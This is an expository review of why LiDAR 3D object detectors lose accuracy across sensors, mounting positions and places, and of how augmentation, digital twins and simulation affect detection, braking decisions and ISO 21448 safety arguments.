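LiDAR records only the near side of a car, so a detector estimates where the far side is from the sizes of the cars in its training data. If it overestimates every dimension by a factor of k, and the box still contains the whole car, the IoU is 1/k³. A box 13 per cent too large in each dimension therefore scores 0.69, below KITTI's threshold of 0.7, even if its centre is correct.

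An unfamiliar road layout can also cause a detector to make mistakes. Most detectors receive each point's coordinates relative to the sensor. Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025) argue in *GBlobs* that this leads detectors to learn more about where cars usually are and less about what they look like. On wider roads, or at junctions with unfamiliar angles, cars appear where the training data had few.

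The sensor determines how many beams hit an object and at what angles. The beams cover 26.8 degrees vertically in KITTI, 20 degrees in Waymo Open's main sensor, and 40 degrees in nuScenes, whose sensor has half as many lasers as either of the others. If the beams were evenly spaced, they would be 0.43, 0.32 and 1.29 degrees apart vertically, respectively.

Mounting height affects which parts of the road the sensor can see. With the lowest beam pointing 30 degrees down, as in nuScenes, a sensor 1.5 m above the road sees no ground within 2.6 m, and one at 2.5 m sees none within 4.3 m. But the higher sensor sees over obstacles better. In a test with a 128-beam roadside LiDAR, *MR-LiDAR* (2026) found that raising the sensor from 1.5 to 2.5 m shortened the hidden stretch of road behind a car from 10.0 to 4.6 m. Height also shifts the vertical coordinate of every point, so researchers usually align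 two datasets by hand before testing a detector across them.

### Dropping beams

Eskandar and colleagues, whose 2024 results favoured clear-weather training data, also tested changes of sensor and place. They trained nine detectors on one kind of scan and tested them on another, in six combinations. VOTR-TSD, a hybrid detector that uses a transformer (a network that relates distant parts of a scene to each other), had the highest average AP for cars, 41.3. PointRCNN had the lowest, 29.4. But the choice of detector could not make up for a large domain shift. When trained on Waymo Open and tested on KITTI, none of the nine scored above 21.4 on cars.

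They then altered PV-RCNN's training scans in several ways. The table gives AP for cars. In the first two columns, the training scans are KITTI's original 64-beam scans and the test scans are KITTI scans with beams removed.

| Training scans | KITTI, 32 beams | KITTI, 16 beams | From Waymo Open to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.6 | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| With pasted objects | 78.0 | 57.6 | 15.9 |
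| With beams dropped at random | 82.7 | 71.6 | 24.0 |
| From the target dataset | 81.5 | 72.7 | 37.9 |

Beam dropping halved the number of beams in 30 per cent of the training scans and quartered it in 20 per cent. In tests on 16-beam scans, this closed 94 per cent of the gap between the unaltered detector and one trained on 16-beam scans, but it closed only 21 per cent of the gap when the detector moved from one real sensor to another. Eskandar and colleagues point out that the first result is so good because the same operation produced both the training and the test scans.

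The beam angles help explain the second. Keeping every fourth Waymo beam gives an average spacing of about 1.27 degrees, very close to that of nuScenes. But nuScenes also has beams that point further up and further down than any of Waymo's, and deleting beams cannot add these. Eskandar and colleagues found that differences in vertical coverage were the hardest to overcome.

Pasting objects from the source dataset, which usually helps on the same sensor, lowered AP on nuScenes by 4.5 points. At 16 beams, it raised AP for cars but cut AP for pedestrians from 27.1 to 14.5. Pasted objects keep the source sensor's point pattern, so the detector may learn that pattern more strongly. The drop in AP disappeared for nuScenes cars when the pasted objects came from KITTI, a third dataset.

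Making a voxel detector's cells taller also helped with sparse scans, because fewer beams leave more cells empty and taller cells are more likely to catch a point. Doubling the cell height from 6.25 to 12.5 cm raised average AP by up to 7 points at 16 beams.

### Resizing cars

Eskandar and colleagues tried to make the voxel detector SECOND less dependent on car size by training it on Waymo scans with the cars and their bounding boxes randomly resized.

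| Version of SECOND | Waymo Open | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.4 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Cars resized at random | 49.0 | 41.9 | 14.1 |
| Standard training, template box tuned for the target | – | 66.8 | 21.3 |

Resizing the cars in the training scans raised AP by 25.5 points on KITTI but lowered it by 4.6 on nuScenes and 8.4 on Waymo Open. Average car sizes in Waymo Open and nuScenes are close, so training the detector on other sizes could add little there. A developer should therefore measure cars in the new city before deciding whether to resize the training cars.

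The last row involves no retraining. SECOND starts from a template box, called an anchor, and predicts corrections to it. Changing only the template raised AP on KITTI by 50 points, so the original detector must have found most of the cars but drawn their boxes badly. The score of 66.8 is optimistic because the researchers tuned the template on the same labelled KITTI scans they used to compute the score. The best template was smaller than the one used in training even where the new cars were larger, so a developer cannot just set it to the average size of local cars.

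Malić and colleagues likewise changed the detector's input and left the training scans alone. For each cell with N points pᵢ and mean μ, the detector receives the covariance matrix

Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ

instead of coordinates. Moving the whole cell changes every pᵢ and μ by the same amount, so the matrix describes the local shape of a surface regardless of where it is. With this input, Voxel R-CNN beat three methods that alter training scans, including the deformed objects of Lehner and colleagues. Its lead in AP, averaged over three classes, was more than 21 points from Waymo Open to KITTI and more than 12 from nuScenes to KITTI. From Waymo Open to nuScenes it gained relatively little, which Malić and colleagues put down to the step from dense to sparse scans.

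### Two vehicles in the same country

Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita's *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the sensors than comparisons between public datasets do. Their company, TIER IV, recorded scans in Japan with a robotaxi and a self-driving bus and labelled both sets by the same rules. The taxi has a 128-beam LiDAR on the roof and smaller ones around it, while the bus carries its LiDARs at the front, rear and front corners.

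A detector trained on the taxi's scans had an average AP of 53.1 over five classes when tested on the bus's scans, compared with 62.0 for one trained on the bus's scans. Training the taxi detector further on a tenth of the labelled bus data, at most about 1,300 scans, raised its average AP to 61.8. Pseudo-labels did not help (52.0), although they had worked better than simulation in real rain.

Even this gap of 9 points is probably not all due to the sensors. About four fifths of the gain from the labelled bus data came from one class, buses. AP on the bus's scans rose from 36.4 to 70.9 for buses, but only from 72.0 to 73.7 for cars. The taxi detector was also poor at finding buses in the taxi's own scans, where its AP rose from 49.7 to 66.4 when Tanaka and colleagues added the bus's data to its training, so the taxi recordings may have contained too few buses.

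The loss can be worse with a different type of LiDAR. *A Multi-modal Detection System for Infrastructure-based Freight Signal Priority* describes a 2026 project to build a roadside system that gives trucks a green light. The team tried PointPillars trained on nuScenes, but it failed on the site's own scans, especially those from a solid-state LiDAR with a different scanning pattern, so they went back to a conventional detector.

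### Training on a simulated copy of the place

If the new site is known in advance, a developer can build a digital twin (a simulated copy of the place) and train the detector on scans of it. A 2026 competition tested this at two junctions, in Hannover and Los Angeles. Entrants could train only on synthetic scans, and the organisers scored their detectors on 50 real roadside scans from each junction.

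Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, won the Hannover part. They found that cars in the twin had about half as many visible points as real cars at the same distance, and that those points covered 3.4 × 1.4 m rather than 4.0 × 1.8 m. They enlarged the cars and kept more of their points, then trained three detectors further on the corrected scans. AP for cars on real validation scans rose from about 56 to 63 for all three, though some of the gain may come from the extra training itself.

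The detector also mistook objects missing from the twin for pedestrians. In Los Angeles, two thirds of its confident pedestrian boxes on validation scans were on bollards, bins, shrubs and similar clutter. Chen and Kuo added such objects to the twin as unlabelled background so that the detector could learn to ignore them.

Chen and Kuo's realism score shows how little a statistical match can reveal about objects. The competition compared pooled points from synthetic and real scans, and the raw digital twin scored 0.589. Chen and Kuo then divided the space into small cells and matched the point density in each to that of real scans, filling gaps with random points. This raised the score to 0.947, almost equal to the 0.949 between two sets of real scans, although only 29 per cent of the points came from the twin.

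Gains also shrank between validation and the final test. Correcting truck sizes in Los Angeles added 17 AP points on validation scans and 7.6 on test scans. Adjusting truck lengths in Hannover added 9.6 points on validation scans but lost 2.1 on test scans, because the validation scans contained only a handful of different trucks. Corrections for systematic differences typically kept between a quarter and three quarters of their validation gain on the test. The winning entry averaged only 20.5 AP over the seven Hannover classes. It had used measurements from that junction throughout, so its score does not show how the detector would do at a third junction.

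Real labels remain useful even after training on carefully simulated data. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) trained a detector on scans from the CARLA simulator and then on real KITTI scans. The detector performed almost as well as one trained on all of KITTI when it used a small portion of the real data, and slightly better when it used the full set.

### Moving the sensor by computer

A program can also calculate how a recorded scene would look from another mounting position. *PSA-SSL* (2025) trains with one such method, LiDomAug, which resamples a scan for a different beam layout and sensor pose. *Instant LiDAR* (2026) first reconstructs the scene in 3D, then moves the sensor 3 m to the left, about the width of a lane. In all six Waymo scenes tested, a detector found vehicles more accurately in these shifted scans than in those from two other programs.

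This makes the shifted cars recognisable, but nobody can check whether they are accurate, because no real sensor recorded the scene from the new position. The program has to estimate surfaces that the original sensor did not record. Driving two vehicles with different sensor positions along the same road at the same time would provide real scans for comparison.

### From a box to a braking decision

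An increase in AP makes a car safer only if the rest of its software acts on the better boxes. The first stage after detection is usually tracking, which links boxes in successive scans to estimate how each object moves. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built in CARLA whose tracker passes an object to the planner only after it has been detected in four consecutive scans. If a detector finds a car in 90 per cent of scans and its misses are independent, the chance of four detections in a row is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. If it finds the car in 70 per cent of scans, the chance falls to 24 per cent. In practice, misses cluster, since a car hidden in one scan is often still hidden in the next.

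Small position errors can also become large speed errors at this stage, because the same system estimates speed from the last two box centres. At 20 scans a second, moving one centre by 10 cm changes the estimated speed by 2 m/s. The box would still have an IoU of about 0.95 with a 4 m car, so the error would not lower AP.

Cameras and radar may already detect what the LiDAR detector misses. Suppose the LiDAR misses 20 per cent of pedestrians and the camera misses 10 per cent, independently. Together they then miss 2 per cent. Retraining that halves the LiDAR's misses would reduce this to 1 per cent if the misses stayed independent, but it would stay at 2 per cent if the camera had already found all the pedestrians that the LiDAR newly detects. Shared misses matter most in fog or heavy snow, where both sensors tend to fail on the same distant objects.

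Finally, the planner chooses a path and a speed. Its choice may stay the same if the detector misses a car parked on the far side of the road, but missing a car directly ahead can cause a crash. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) therefore scores a detector by how much its errors change a trained planner's output, so a perfect detector scores zero.

### Do better detectors crash less?

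Schreier and colleagues tested whether a detector's AP predicts how well a car drives with it. They ran eight types of LiDAR detector, each at two stages of training, on the same 36 simulated routes with the same tracker and planner. The table gives the strength of the correlation, from 0 to 1.

| Measure of detection | With driving score | With number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
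| AP | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Weighting AP so that nearby objects count for more raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955. Detectors with a higher AP crashed less in this simulation, and the simple score predicted collisions better than the planner-based measure. With 16 detectors, though, a correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.97, and two versions of the same detector are not fully independent. Schreier and colleagues also used only one planner. They compared detectors that differ widely in quality, so their results provide little evidence about a retrained detector that gains 1 or 2 points.

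Other evidence comes from a camera-based system. *OmniSCS* (2026) retrained UniAD, which detects objects and plans a path, on synthetic dangerous scenes made from eight nuScenes recordings. After retraining, the collision rate of UniAD's planned paths fell by 9.7 per cent. The plans were only checked against recorded traffic, and no car drove them.

Checks on recorded drives can be misleading. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) retrained a camera-based planner at Toyota's North American research division. Its score on recorded drives rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but its collision rate also rose, from 4.4 to 12.2 per cent, when it controlled a simulated car. The score covered each whole planned path, but the car follows only the first part before planning again, and a small speed error in that part builds up. Because the study retrained a planner rather than a detector,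 its results are a warning only about the evaluation method.

Comparing methods by their collision counts requires a lot of driving, even in a simulator. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compared ways of running a camera detector on 155 CARLA routes, three times each. Depending on the method, 2 to 8 of the 465 runs had a preventable collision. If two equally safe methods had 10 such collisions between them, a split at least as uneven as 2 and 8 would occur by chance about one time in nine. The paper therefore presents its results as a study of braking, not of safety.

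In a simulation with a complete LiDAR system, *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) found that misplaced boxes delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases, so detection errors can affect braking. None of these studies retrains a LiDAR detector on altered scans and then measures whether the car brakes earlier or crashes less.

### What operators have published

Since at least 2018, companies have published descriptions of how they produce synthetic LiDAR data. *Augmented LiDAR Simulator for Autonomous Driving* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a Baidu program that inserts artificial cars and pedestrians into real street scans. In *LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, Wong and colleagues, 2020), Uber's self-driving group took the moving objects from its own recordings as well as the streets. It built a catalogue of both from its fleet's drives in several cities and combined them into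 new scenes.

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) presents a generative model that produces LiDAR point clouds of events Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as an elephant on the road or snow on a tropical street. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into simulated camera and LiDAR data, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Google describes the purpose as "to train autonomous vehicles" in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo Catches World Model Fever*.

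These descriptions of practice show that operators can generate such scans and intend to use them, but they include no measurements of a detector before and after training on the scans. Baidu's researchers did publish such measurements for the later program LiDAR-Aug, but the data of Fang and colleagues come from KITTI, not from cars in service. TIER IV measured results on company vehicles when it compared its taxi and bus, but the retraining used real scans.

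No public study seems to isolate how retraining detectors on synthetic LiDAR data affects cars in service, though operators may have internal results. A fleet's overall crash rate cannot show this effect, because companies change maps, planners, sensors and routes along with the detector. Incident reports cannot show it either unless they trace the failure to the LiDAR detector.

A direct road comparison would be very expensive. Suppose the crashes that retraining could prevent happen once per million kilometres, and retraining halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the old and new versions would each have to drive about 47 million km. It would be far cheaper to replay the same recorded drives through the full software with the original detector, the retrained one and an untransformed control, and compare when each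 version would brake. This would show whether retraining changes any decisions, but not how other drivers would have reacted.

### What ISO 21448 asks of simulated evidence

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed, such as when a working LiDAR's detector misses a car in snow. A burnt-out laser falls under a different standard, ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, developers have to identify the conditions that can trigger such failures, test the dangerous situations they know about, and argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

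Transformed scans suit the second of these tasks best. A developer who knows that half-hidden cyclists cause missed detections can test a detector on thousands of them, using expert-derived tests like those of Speth and colleagues. Transformed scans are much weaker evidence about unknown situations, because nobody has thought to program them.

The standard allows simulation alongside test tracks and public roads, but developers are expected to justify that a simulation is realistic enough for the claim it supports. It sets no required AP or realism score. The Hannover twin illustrates why a general score would not be enough. To support a claim about missed cars in snow, a developer would have to compare the detector's errors in simulated and real snow, using the sensor and vehicle that will go into service.
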